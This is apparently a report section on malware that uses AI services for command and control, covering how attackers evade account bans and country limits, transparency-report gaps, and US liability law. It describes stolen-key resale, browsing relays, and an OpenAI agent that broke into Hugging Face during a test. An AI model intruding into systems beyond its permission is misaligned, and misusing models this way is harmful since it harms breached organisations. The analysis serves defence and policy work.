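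Less information is available about xAI's response. Check Point doesn't describe one. On 20 February 2026, three days after Check Point published its research, a small website called Intelligibberish wrote that xAI had not commented publicly on any changes to Grok. xAI may have changed Grok without announcing it.

### Restricting who can use a model

Banning an account achieves little if the attacker can open another within minutes. In a campaign called ScopeCreep, Russian-speaking attackers used temporary email accounts for one-off ChatGPT sessions to make small improvements to their malware. Cybersecurity Help's *OpenAI bans accounts linked to Russian and Chinese threat actors* reports that OpenAI banned the accounts, but a ban matters little to an attacker who uses each account only once. Spreading the work across accounts also leaves less evidence in each one.

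Restrictions by country are also easy to avoid. OpenAI does not offer its models in China, but its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups, probably based there, that gained access through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. OpenAI inferred their origin partly from the language and content of their requests, which it could see only once they were using its models.

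A well-funded customer can open many accounts. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* reports that Anthropic alleges operators affiliated with Alibaba used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train Alibaba's Qwen models on them. At its peak, the operation exchanged nearly 3 million messages with Claude in a day. This was a commercial dispute, not an intrusion, but the same weakness in account checks would help an attacker who needed replacement accounts.

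Anthropic also accuses two other Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot, of secretly passing their customers' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as their own. Anthropic competes with both companies, so its claims warrant some caution. If they are right, a request from malware designed to use DeepSeek, such as CLOSEDQUORUM, could reach Anthropic. DeepSeek would know which customer sent it, but Anthropic would see only the account DeepSeek was using. If Anthropic closed that account, DeepSeek could send the next request through another, and the attacker might not notice.

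Providers can also limit who may use their most capable models. A trusted access programme gives approved users, such as security researchers, access to models or functions that the provider withholds from others. The purpose is to avoid judging every request on its wording alone. Biasini considers the central problem for safeguards to be allowing legitimate security work without helping attackers. Checking users gives the provider some of the missing context, but it takes time and reduces users' privacy, and an independent researcher may find it harder to qualify than a large company does.

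Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models in the period it reviewed. All the cyber cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic points to the extra safeguards on Fable and Mythos, which may well have helped. But attackers may also have had less opportunity to use these models, or Anthropic may have failed to detect some misuse.

Restricting access to a model also creates new targets. The criminals who attacked some 30 AI companies wanted a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. They broke into an AI vendor's automated testing system and stole the vendor's keys to several providers' services. They then tried more than a dozen ways to reach the unreleased model, but all of them failed. Anthropic has seen other groups try to reach restricted models through vendors, outside evaluators and trusted access programmes. A provider that approves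 a company for access therefore depends on how well that company protects its keys.

The same criminals knew how to defeat know-your-customer checks, which verify a customer's identity. They opened verified accounts at financial exchanges and online marketplaces, and tricked real people into completing an identity check, then took over the approved session. Anthropic does not report that they used these methods against an AI provider, but such methods mean that someone other than the person who passed the check can control an approved account.

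Free and anonymous access remains the easiest route for an attacker who needs only a few answers. Running a long campaign with a model requires much heavier use, which is one reason attackers steal paying customers' keys. Stricter checks on new customers would not prevent those thefts. Anthropic describes a trade in which criminals collect keys from public code, mobile apps and infected computers, then sell them to unauthorised resellers, who replace each key as its credit runs out.

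Some resellers cheat their customers too. One group offered cheap access to Claude but secretly sent the requests to a different model. Its software also stole the buyers' Anthropic login details, which the group sold to other resellers. Anthropic advises organisations to buy access only through authorised channels.

### Warning victims and sharing evidence

When attackers use a model to help carry out an intrusion, the AI provider may learn a good deal about the victims, because the requests can include names of organisations, lists of machines and samples of stolen data. In the SesameOp case, however, OpenAI had mainly encrypted messages and computer names.

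Anthropic contacted victims of the ShinyHunters affiliates, as well as government authorities and other companies, to help deal with the breaches. This is the clearest published case of an AI provider warning victims about an attack that involved its model, although Anthropic does not say how many it reached or how soon. Deciding whom to warn can be difficult. When the affiliates broke into one software company, they took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, and a similar breach affected thousands. The AI provider has no relationship with most of these organisations, so it may have to rely on the software company to tell them. The owner of a stolen AI key is easier to reach because they are already one of the provider's customers.

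In May 2026, Google reported that criminals had planned to exploit a previously unknown flaw in a widely used program for managing computer systems. The flaw would have let someone with a stolen password get past the second login check. Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026) reports that Google worked with the vendor to disclose the flaw before the planned attacks. Google says its discovery may have prevented them.

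Google believes the criminals used AI, but not Gemini, to develop their attack, so it probably had no account to close. It could still help because its researchers study attacks wherever they occur, whereas a company that examines only its own customers' requests would have missed this one.

Providers can also publish indicators of compromise, traces that other organisations can search for in their own records. For the ShinyHunters affiliates, Anthropic listed network addresses, Telegram group identifiers and places where they had sent stolen data. A hosting company can check the list for its own machines, and another AI provider can check whether it has received requests from the same addresses. Unlike closing an account, publishing indicators helps against attackers who have already moved elsewhere.

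Some indicators quickly go out of date. The Russian espionage group rebuilt its implants when security products detected them, so a description of the old file would not match the new one. TrendAI makes the same point about the Gemini CLI botnet, whose operator could ask for new file names at any time. TrendAI recommends looking for behaviour that is harder to change, such as a program that contacts the same server every few seconds. Anthropic argues that attackers could now, in theory, replace their tools faster than defenders learn to recognise them.

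Victims may also be unable to tell which provider to contact. Scientific American reports that Hugging Face did not know which model was behind an intrusion it disclosed on 16 July 2026. OpenAI confirmed five days later that its own agent had caused the intrusion during a test, according to ORX's *OpenAI agent autonomously conducts cyberattack at tech firm in testing*.

### Suing the resellers: Storm-2139

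In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139, which was using keys stolen from customers to sell access to the Azure OpenAI Service, where Microsoft's cloud platform runs OpenAI's models for businesses. Some members wrote the software, others supplied it to buyers, and the buyers used it to make images that Microsoft prohibits, including sexual images of celebrities. The case doesn't involve an intrusion into a victim's network, but the group relied on the same kind of stolen key that the ShinyHunters affiliates used for their attacks.

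Microsoft's first complaint was against ten unidentified people, and court orders allowed the company to seize a website central to the operation. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) explains that the filing also helped it learn more about the group. By 27 February 2025, about two months after the filing, Microsoft had named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations.

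Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) accuses the defendants of breaking into computers, getting around technical protections, infringing trademarks and running a racketeering operation. It also makes two claims under Virginia law, for interfering with Microsoft's property and with its contracts. To bring foreign defendants before a court in Virginia, Microsoft argues that they chose website addresses managed by companies in that state and sent images through an Amazon computer there.

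A lawsuit can reach parts of an operation outside the provider's service. Microsoft could disable a stolen key, but the group could replace it. Seizing the website disrupted the supply to many buyers at once. Other companies also stood to benefit, because the complaint alleges that some defendants had adapted the tools to work with stolen Google keys and several other AI services.

When the court made the case public in January 2025, members of the group quickly began speculating about who the unnamed defendants were. Several people, some of them suspected members, emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame others. Some also published the lawyers' personal details. Microsoft sees this as proof that the suit was a powerful deterrent. The messages suggest that it damaged trust within the group, but they date from the first weeks and don't show whether members stopped or found another supplier. A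 judgment from an American court may also be hard to enforce against people in Iran or Vietnam.

The amended complaint adds three users, apparently in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark. They had used the stolen access but, as far as Microsoft could tell, had not made anything that broke its content rules. A filter that checked only for prohibited images would presumably not have flagged them, even though someone else was paying for every request.

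## What transparency reports count and leave out

Most of what the public knows about attackers' use of AI services comes from the providers' transparency reports and threat reports. Transparency reports give totals for a period, such as the number of accounts closed, while threat reports describe a few attacks in detail. Neither shows how often malware uses an AI service for command and control (C2), or how much of this abuse the provider misses.

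### Totals and selected cases

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The total covers breaches of its usage policy, its terms of service and its rules on which countries it serves, and Anthropic does not break it down by type of misuse. A separate publication covers the 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. That is less than 0.01% of the larger figure, even though the period is about twice as long. Attackers may be more common among banned users than this suggests, because Anthropic could be closing many of their accounts for other reasons before it sees an attack.

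Cloudflare also reports individual cases and totals separately. Its threat report names groups that ran C2 through GitHub and Google Calendar, but its transparency report has no category for C2.

A threat report is good evidence that an attack happened and of how it worked, but poor evidence of how often attacks happen, because the company chooses which cases to include. Anthropic could describe ten intrusions in one edition and five in the next even if the number of attacks had not changed. OpenAI's 2026 reports describe no live intrusions, perhaps because OpenAI found few or because it chose to write about something else. Google's reports on the misuse of Gemini have the same limitation.

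### What the latest statistics cover

GitHub bans C2, but it leaves malware out of its figures on appeals and restored accounts. GitHub's *Appeals and other reinstatements* defines abuse for these figures as violations of its acceptable use policies "except for spam, phishing, and malware". An earlier edition of GitHub's *Transparency Center* listed 8,829 hidden accounts and 30,371 disabled projects under this heading. Tucker (2026) announced the full-year data for 2025 in *Developer policy update*. Such figures would presumably not include the 16 items that GitHub removed after Yao and colleagues reported them.

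Discord used to report malware in a narrower category. NEWS.am's *Discord blocks over 28 million accounts in 3 months* describes an older quarterly report, in which Discord said it had blocked 6,150 accounts for spreading malware, trading game cheats or deceptive software, or stealing login tokens. Discord (2026) now groups malware with phishing, financial scams and other fraud as "Deceptive Practices". Between March 2025 and March 2026, it disabled 275,858 accounts and removed 185,388 servers (its name for users' communities) in this category. Those servers made up four in five of all it removed for reasons other than spam, but outsiders can't tell how many involved malware.

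Discord also defines "actions taken" inconsistently, excluding permanent closures in one place and calling them a subset of these actions in another. Only the first definition fits the data, since Discord lists 20,853 actions for platform manipulation and 1,457,752 closed accounts.

Cloudflare publishes more about how it finds abuse on its hosting products. In the second half of 2025 it received 258,592 phishing reports and acted on 177,864, and it took another 237,822 actions on its own initiative. But phishing is the only technical attack it counts separately. For websites it does not host, Cloudflare combines phishing with other technical abuse in a total of about 430,000 actions.

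Google's EU report for the first half of 2025 covers Search, Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube, but not Sheets, Calendar or Gemini, so action against command-and-control (C2) in a spreadsheet would fall outside it. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains how OpenAI calculated the figures it publishes under EU rules.

| Report | What it counts | Malware or C2 category | How the provider found cases | Response times | Errors and appeals |
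|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, January–June 2026 | Banned accounts | None | Not given for bans | None | 398,000 appeals, 42,000 successful |
| Discord, March 2025–March 2026 | Accounts, servers, user reports | Malware combined with fraud | Not linked to outcomes | None | 38,457 appeals over deceptive practices, about 3% successful |
| Cloudflare, July–December 2025, hosting products | Reports and actions | None; phishing only | Outside reports or own initiative | Medians, separately for automated and other responses | 840 phishing appeals; no success rate |
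| GitHub, 2025 | Accounts and projects | Excluded from abuse figures | Not given for malware | None in the headline figures | Restored accounts and projects, excluding malware cases |
| OpenAI, EU, 2025 | Notices and actions | None in the standard form | Orders, notices or own initiative | Medians | Complaints and reversals |

### Why a rise in bans is hard to interpret

Suppose that a provider bans 100 accounts for malware in the first half of a year and 200 in the second. At least three different changes could produce these numbers:

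| What changed | Attackers' accounts | Bans | Attackers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| More abuse | 200, then 400 | 100, then 200 | 100, then 200 |
| Better detection | 200, then 200 | 100, then 200 | 100, then 0 |
| A broader rule, which now also covers selling stolen keys | 200, then 200 | 100, then 200, including 100 key sellers | 100, then 100 |

Customers are less safe in the first case, safer in the second and about as safe as before in the third. A report that gives only the number of bans would look the same in all three.

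A rise in enforcement actions can reflect better tools, more abuse, or both. Cloudflare's own-initiative actions against phishing almost tripled between the first and second halves of 2025, from 82,498 to 237,822. Over the same period, the share of phishing reports it resolved automatically rose from 62% to 89%, which suggests better tools. But the number of reports it received also roughly doubled, so there may have been more phishing too. In *Innovating to address streaming abuse*, Cloudflare links an earlier, temporary surge in 2024 to its expanded use of automation.

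How people report abuse can also affect the totals. TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims* attributes a pattern in GitHub's copyright data to a few bulk complaints about projects with many copies. Cloudflare says language models make it easy to produce many poor or malicious abuse reports. Discord warns that user reports do not measure how common abuse is, because one incident can generate several reports and another none.

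Estimating what a provider misses requires a set of cases that the provider did not select. Yao and colleagues had one because they started from malware samples and worked back to the services. An AI provider could run a similar test by collecting malware samples from security companies, extracting the API keys and counting how many it had disabled before anyone reported them. The result would still leave out undiscovered malware.

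### What the EU requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires many online companies to publish figures on content moderation. It applies to "intermediary services", which carry or store information for their users. Article 15, as reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires a public report at least once a year. Depending on the type of service, the report covers:

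- orders from national authorities and the median time the company took to carry them out;
- notices of illegal content, the company's response and its median response time;
- action that the company took on its own initiative, by type of violation and method of detection;
- complaints about its decisions, and how many it reversed;
- its use of automated tools, with their accuracy and possible error rate.

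The reporting duty extends to cloud hosts, and AWS's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers Amazon's cloud business for 2025. Small companies are exempt. *Exclusion of micro and small enterprises*, a guide from Bulgaria's Communications Regulation Commission, defines these as companies with fewer than 50 employees and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. A small paste site or reseller of AI access could therefore be exempt.

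Companies used to choose their own format for transparency reports. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced standard forms, and the Commission says the first harmonised reports appeared in February 2026. The standard forms already make comparison easier. Maynard, for example, has combined the reports of 33 services for the second half of 2025 in a single dashboard.

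The forms are much less useful for C2. Phishing has its own line under "Scams and/or fraud", but malware and C2 have none. A company may add a line with its own description, so it could report C2 without waiting for a change in the law. But it would have to put that line under a main heading, and companies might choose different ones, such as fraud or public security. The heading for other breaches of a company's terms covers only action on the company's own initiative, so a case that began with a researcher's notice would have to go under another heading.

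The rules for response times also allow flattering results. Response time is measured from when the company receives a notice, which leaves out any time the malware spent undetected, and the company may exclude notices on which it decided not to act. Cases still awaiting a decision are left out because they have no finishing time. GitHub eventually removed 16 items for Yao and colleagues, but it had removed only one by the time they wrote their paper, so a median calculated then would have described a single case.

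OpenAI's median for a broad category can also be misleading, because it is the median of the subcategories' medians, regardless of how many notices each contains. If two subcategories each had five notices and a median of one hour, and a third had 1,000 notices and a median of 100 hours, OpenAI would report one hour for the whole category, although the typical notice took about 100 hours.

The forms cover missed abuse indirectly. Companies have to report their automated tools' precision (the share of flagged items that really broke a rule) and recall (the share of rule-breaking items that the tools flagged). To estimate recall, reviewers have to check a sample that includes unflagged items and recognise the violations. This works for sexual images but would not work for SesameOp's encrypted messages, which a human reviewer could not have recognised either.

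Companies also have to estimate how much illegal content users see, for example as a share of all views. This measure suits a video platform, but a C2 message may be read by only one implant in a victim company's network.

### Which AI services the rules reach

OpenAI's report for 2025 covers ChatGPT, its search function, the catalogue of custom GPTs, a developer forum and the first version of the Sora video generator. It does not list the API. SesameOp, OpenAI's best-known C2 case, became public during that period but used the API, so it falls outside the services in the report.

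Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some features of Claude.ai, between May and December 2025. Anthropic says the standard form does not always suit such a service. The form is designed for services where users post content for other people to see, whereas most activity in Claude is a private exchange between one customer and a model.

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a status that brings extra duties for services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU (European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with these duties, which include assessing and reducing risks to public security. Anthropic calculated that its EU audience was well below the threshold in the six months to October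 2025.

Lawyers had debated whether a service that writes answers instead of listing links counts as a search engine. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that it does, because the legal test should be what the service is for. The Commission has now designated ChatGPT as a search engine, but *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that the designation rests on the search function and its 159.1 million EU users. Most people use ChatGPT's chat function, which doesn't necessarily search the web. It is unclear how far the extra duties cover the chat function, although OpenAI may have to assess it as a system related to search.

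Of the three ways malware uses AI services, a browsing relay seems closest to the search function because the assistant has to open a web page, but even that is uncertain because the implant specifies the page instead of searching for it. An API that stores customers' files looks more like ordinary hosting, but a model's answer to an implant is not something a customer stored there. The designation therefore does little to reveal when malware uses models to make decisions.

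### A minimum report

AI providers could make their figures comparable by publishing five things about malware that uses their services. They would need to report each one separately for every product, including the API, and state whether they host the model or resell access to it.

| Figure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Incidents by type of use | Storage relay, browsing relay, decision source or other; one incident per campaign, however many accounts or keys it used |
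| Source of detection | The provider's own monitoring, a victim, a security company, another provider or the police |
| Time to takedown | Median and slowest time from the first report or internal alert; open cases listed separately |
| Victims notified | Organisations the provider warned, and those it identified but could not reach; owners of stolen keys listed separately |
| Wrongful suspensions | Accounts closed by mistake, how long they stayed closed, and the result of rechecking a random sample |

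Transparency reports should count campaigns because one attacker can open many accounts. Anthropic alleges that a single operation to copy Claude's abilities used more than 3,500 accounts, which would dominate a count based on accounts alone. Providers would sometimes disagree about where one campaign ends and another begins, so they should also publish the number of accounts and API keys.

When the number of reported cases rises, knowing how they were detected helps explain why. If a provider's own monitoring finds most of the additional cases, better detection becomes a more likely explanation, though more abuse could have the same effect. If the rules change, the report needs to note the change and give figures under both the old and new definitions for at least one period. Anthropic already reports detection sources for child abuse material, dividing most of its 15,079 reports to the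 National Center for Missing & Exploited Children between matches with known images and new material that a classifier found.

Successful appeals are a poor measure of wrongful bans. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, about 11% of those challenged. The company made about 42,000 mistakes if every user with a good case appealed, and about 1.2 million if its error rate was the same among users who did not appeal. The second figure is probably much too high, because people with a good case have more reason to appeal. A provider could narrow this wide range by having a second reviewer examine a few thousand randomly chosen bans.

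An entry for SesameOp would be incomplete even though the case is well documented. It would record that the type of use was a storage relay, that a security company found it, and that OpenAI disabled one key and one account. The response time would be blank because Microsoft's write-up gives no date for its report to OpenAI or for the takedown. It is also unclear whether OpenAI looked for other victims in the disabled account's records.

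Most providers would probably have only a few such incidents a year. A median of three cases means little, so providers should list the individual times until they have more cases. A provider that reports no incidents should also say whether it looked for any.

### Whether disclosure helps attackers

Most of the proposed figures would tell an attacker little, though providers may reasonably object that they would help attackers choose the slowest service or the method that companies detect least often. The operator of an implant already knows when a key stops working, and can compare providers by trying them. Threat reports reveal more, since they often include the network addresses and tools that the provider has recognised. Response speed also seemed to matter little to the phishing criminals Nosyk and colleagues studied, but attackers may choose AI services differently.

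Small numbers are riskier to publish. If a provider reports one browsing relay in six months, the relay's operator may realise that the provider has found it, while a report of none would reassure an attacker who is still using the method. Providers can delay publication until an investigation ends, and combine figures over a longer period when there are fewer than, say, five cases. They can also say who found an incident without revealing the signal that exposed it.

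Detection rates for each method are more sensitive, because they would show attackers where a provider is weak. Independent auditors or approved researchers could examine them in confidence. The DSA already provides for such audits and researcher access at the largest services, and Vermeulen and Lemoine expect ChatGPT's designation to open OpenAI's data to approved researchers who study systemic risks.

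## Who is liable under present law

The attacker is the obvious person to sue after an intrusion, but attackers are often anonymous, abroad or unable to pay. A victim may consider suing the AI provider, which has a known address and more money. No victim of an outside attacker appears to have yet sued the company whose AI service the attacker used, though a complaint could have gone unreported. For now, lawyers have to reason from statutes and judgments about other businesses, such as social networks, internet providers and banks.

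### What the victim would have to prove

In the United States, the victim's most likely claim against the provider is negligence. The victim has to show that the provider owed them a duty of care, breached it and so caused damage that the law compensates. Negligence can rest on a danger the provider should have known about, whereas a claim that the provider helped the attacker normally requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing.

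| Element | Storage relay | Browsing relay | Decision source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Weak: a storage company normally owes nothing to strangers whom its customers harm | Somewhat stronger: the provider's own software fetches the page and delivers the order | Strongest: the provider's model helps choose the harmful act |
| Breach | Ignoring a report that contains the key; hard to show before then if the messages are encrypted | Leaving the function unchanged after a warning such as Check Point's | Answering requests that plainly describe an attack, or ignoring a reported key |
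| Knowledge | Usually none until someone reports the malware | The method is public, but the provider rarely knows of a particular victim | The prompts may reveal the purpose, though perhaps no person reads them |
| Causation | The attacker could have used another storage service | The attacker could have used another assistant or an ordinary server | Another model or built-in rules might have produced the same act |

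The type of damage is a problem in all three cases, because the losses from an intrusion are mostly financial, such as investigators' fees, lost business and perhaps a ransom. Under the "economic loss rule", many American states do not let a victim recover purely financial losses from a stranger who was merely careless. California's Supreme Court applied the rule in 2019 to businesses that lost income when a gas leak drove their customers out of the area. A victim whose files the attacker destroyed could argue that it suffered property damage, but courts have disagreed on whether data counts as property.

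The owner of a stolen API key is the provider's customer, and providers' standard terms commonly make customers responsible for whatever happens under their keys. A victim of NIK C2, which can use a key it finds on the infected machine, might therefore have to pay for the attacker's requests unless the provider waives the bill.

### Section 230 and the difference between stored messages and model answers

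Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, protects American online services from many claims over what their users post. Courts may not treat a service as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". That term covers anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. The protection applies to state-law claims such as negligence but not to federal criminal prosecutions.

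SesameOp fits this rule well. The attackers wrote and encrypted the orders, and OpenAI only stored them. If the victim argued that OpenAI should have found and deleted the messages, OpenAI could reply that deciding what to remove is part of a publisher's work. The messages' privacy would matter little. In *Fields v. Twitter* (2016), a federal trial court in California applied the section to private messages between users, although the appeals court later decided the case on other grounds.

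Section 230 might not block a claim that the provider should have warned the victim. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), a woman sued the owner of a modelling website, alleging that it knew two men were using the site to find women to rape. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Section 230 did not block the claim, because the owner could have warned users without removing anything. The court did not decide whether the owner had a duty to warn. An AI provider that finds computer names in an attacker's account would be in a similar position if the names identify the victim.

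A model's answer is harder to call someone else's content, because the provider's model produces the words even though the attacker supplies the prompt. With LAMEHUG, for example, the attackers described a task and the Qwen model wrote the commands. A host that runs a model could be responsible "in part" for developing such an answer, and would then lose the protection for it. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested this at the Supreme Court's hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google* in February 2023, but his remark is not binding.

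The provider would probably reply that its model is a neutral tool that does what users request. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit protected neutral tools but not a service that materially contributes to what makes the content unlawful. A case over CLOSEDQUORUM would test this distinction, because the malware's author wrote the menu of actions and the models only choose from it.

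A browsing relay falls between these cases. If the assistant copies an instruction from the attacker's page into its summary, the instruction is still largely the attacker's content. In 2016, the Sixth Circuit held that Google was not liable when its search results showed a misleading extract from another website. But a victim could argue that the provider designed the browsing function badly. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit allowed a claim over Snapchat's speed filter, which displayed how fast a user was moving, because the claim concerned the company's own design and not what users posted.

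The Supreme Court left the scope of Section 230 undecided in *Gonzalez*, as Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That Internet Companies Did Not "Aid and Abet" ISIS* (2023) explains. No court appears to have ruled on whether Section 230 covers a model's answer to a malware implant.

Section 230 gives a provider a defence. If that defence does not apply, the victim must still prove its claim.

### Helping an attacker: Taamneh and Cox

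*Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in May 2023, is the leading judgment on when an online service is liable for assisting a wrongdoer. After a member of the Islamic State killed a man at an Istanbul nightclub, the man's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. The family argued that the companies knew the group was using their platforms to recruit and raise money, and did too little to stop it. They relied on a 2016 law that lets Americans sue anyone who knowingly gives substantial assistance to an act of international terrorism.

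The Court unanimously rejected the claim. According to Willamette Law Online's summary, *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), aiding and abetting means "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in the wrong. The companies had treated the group like any other users, and the family could not connect the platforms to this particular attack. Knowing in general that terrorists used the services was not enough.

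An AI provider could make the same argument about a storage relay. OpenAI offered the Assistants API to every developer on the same terms, and it presumably knew that some customers would misuse it. Nothing published suggests that it knew about the SesameOp victim before Microsoft's report.

The argument is less certain when a model makes decisions. In *Taamneh*, the Court accepted that a supplier might be liable if it provided routine services in an unusual way, or sold goods so dangerous that supplying a terrorist group would amount to helping with an attack. It cited a 1943 case in which a drug company kept selling a doctor far more morphine than his patients could have needed. A victim might compare a model that is good at hacking to the morphine. The comparison is strongest if the provider withholds a model from the public because of its hacking ability and then gives access to an unsuitable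 customer. It is weak for CLOSEDQUORUM, which needed only general-purpose models.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote a short concurrence to emphasise the decision's limits, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*. Different facts could lead to a different result, and the Court was interpreting a particular terrorism statute, which has a clause about helpers. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, lets victims sue "the violator" but has no such clause. In *Central Bank of Denver* (1994), the Supreme Court declined to assume that a right to sue a wrongdoer includes a right to sue those who helped. The hacking law also expressly excludes civil claims for negligently designed software.

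State law gives the victim more grounds to sue. California's computer crime law, Penal Code section 502, covers anyone who knowingly and without permission helps provide a means of unlawful access to a computer, and the computer's owner can sue. The victim would still have to prove that the AI provider acted knowingly.

Automated filters make it harder to define when a provider knows about an attack. If a classifier flags a request as part of an attack but no employee reads the alert, the victim would argue that the company knew, and the company would reply that a score in a database is not knowledge. No court appears to have settled this question for an AI service. A rule that treated every alert as knowledge might discourage providers from monitoring for attacks.

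The Supreme Court went further in protecting a service in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, decided on 25 March 2026. Music companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, over customers who shared songs illegally. Cox had received at least 163,148 infringement notices over two years but terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement, according to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

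The Court held that continuing to serve customers it knew to be infringers did not by itself make Cox liable. The music companies had to prove that Cox intended its service to be a means of infringement. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that this intent can be proved only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it.

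*Cox* is a copyright decision and does not control a claim over hacking. An AI provider sued for ignoring a report about a malicious API key would still cite it, since Cox ignored far more reports and won. The victim could reply that an AI company runs a model and produces the output, while an internet provider carries whatever its customers send. Someone who strips a model of its safeguards and advertises it to criminals would have trouble with either test, because the service looks tailored to crime.

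The judgment also addresses the safe harbour in US copyright law, which shields internet companies that meet certain conditions, such as having a policy for terminating repeat infringers. Sony argued that this safe harbour would have little purpose if companies like Cox were not liable in the first place. According to Mondaq's *Supreme Court Clarifies Limits of Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*, the Court replied that the safe harbour creates defences and does not itself impose liability.

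### Negligence when a criminal intervenes

American courts generally do not require a business to protect strangers from crimes committed by its customers. In *Eisenberg v. Wachovia Bank* (2002), a man had lost money to a fraudster who used an account at the bank. The federal appeals court in Richmond held that the bank owed him no duty of care because he was not its customer. An attacker's victim is usually a stranger to the AI provider too.

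One exception is *Tarasoff* (1976), in which the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who learns that a patient is dangerous may have to protect the intended victim. British Columbia makes a similar argument in its suit against OpenAI over a school shooting. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) notes that the province alleges OpenAI could have prevented the shooting by telling police about the shooter's use of ChatGPT. If the province wins, victims of intrusions could argue that a provider should have warned them when an attacker's requests identified them as targets. But a therapist has a close professional relationship with a patient, whereas an AI provider may have only a user's API key and payment card.

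Another exception covers businesses that create the danger. Two California cases about vehicles show where the line might fall. In *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), a car owner who had left the key in the ignition was not liable when a thief injured someone. A year later, in *Richardson v. Ham*, the same court held that a company could be liable after intruders started its unlocked bulldozer, which ran out of control and hit a house. A bulldozer left overnight attracts people who cannot drive it, and it can do enormous damage.

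An ordinary storage service seems closer to the car, while a model with strong hacking capabilities seems closer to the bulldozer. The car case would also help a business whose API key an attacker stole and used against someone else. These are only analogies, and no court appears to have applied either case to an AI model.

If the provider did owe a duty, it could still be liable despite the attacker's crime. Courts often hold a careless business liable for a crime when the risk of that crime is what made its conduct careless. Since Check Point published its test in February 2026, it has been hard for a provider to argue that nobody could foresee attackers using an AI assistant's web browsing as a relay.

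The victim must also show that the provider's conduct made a difference. The seller of x47.c says that stored rules take over if calls to Grok fail, so xAI could argue that the implant would have done much the same damage without Grok. CLOSEDQUORUM chooses actions by a vote among four models. If all four voted to steal passwords, each provider could argue that its own model's answer changed nothing, because the other three votes would have been enough.

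The American Law Institute publishes summaries of the law that many courts follow. Its *Restatement (Third) of Torts* rejects this reasoning when several careless parties together did more than enough to cause the harm, because otherwise all of them would escape liability. The victim would still have to prove that each provider was careless, which is difficult if each one received only a short question. The victim might also never learn how the models voted unless the implant or the providers kept a record.

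### The suits over the Hugging Face intrusion

The nearest cases concern an AI company's own agents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and on 29 September a non-profit law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in a California state court. LASST alleges that OpenAI violated Penal Code section 502. It argues that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

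LASST, which is not the company the agents attacked, has to show an injury of its own to sue under California's Unfair Competition Law. It points to dozens of hours its staff spent briefing people about the incident. It seeks court orders but no damages. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said the group went ahead because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, was not taking action. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

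California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards, misled the public about safety, and became a "public nuisance", meaning that it interfered with rights the public shares. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) lists what he wants from the court:

- orders to stop the alleged practices and abate the nuisance;
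- a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant;
- repayment of money that OpenAI obtained improperly, and any profits from the violations.

OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

OpenAI cannot blame a customer in either suit, because no outside criminal chose Hugging Face as the target. That defense would be the main difficulty for a victim of SesameOp or CLOSEDQUORUM. Section 230 also seems of little use to OpenAI here, because the agents were its own.

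LASST relies on a California law, Civil Code section 1714.46, that took effect on 1 January 2026. The law bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It applies to harm of any kind, so it could also help the victim of an outside attacker. But it removes only that defence. The provider can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else caused it, and after an ordinary intrusion it would blame the attacker.

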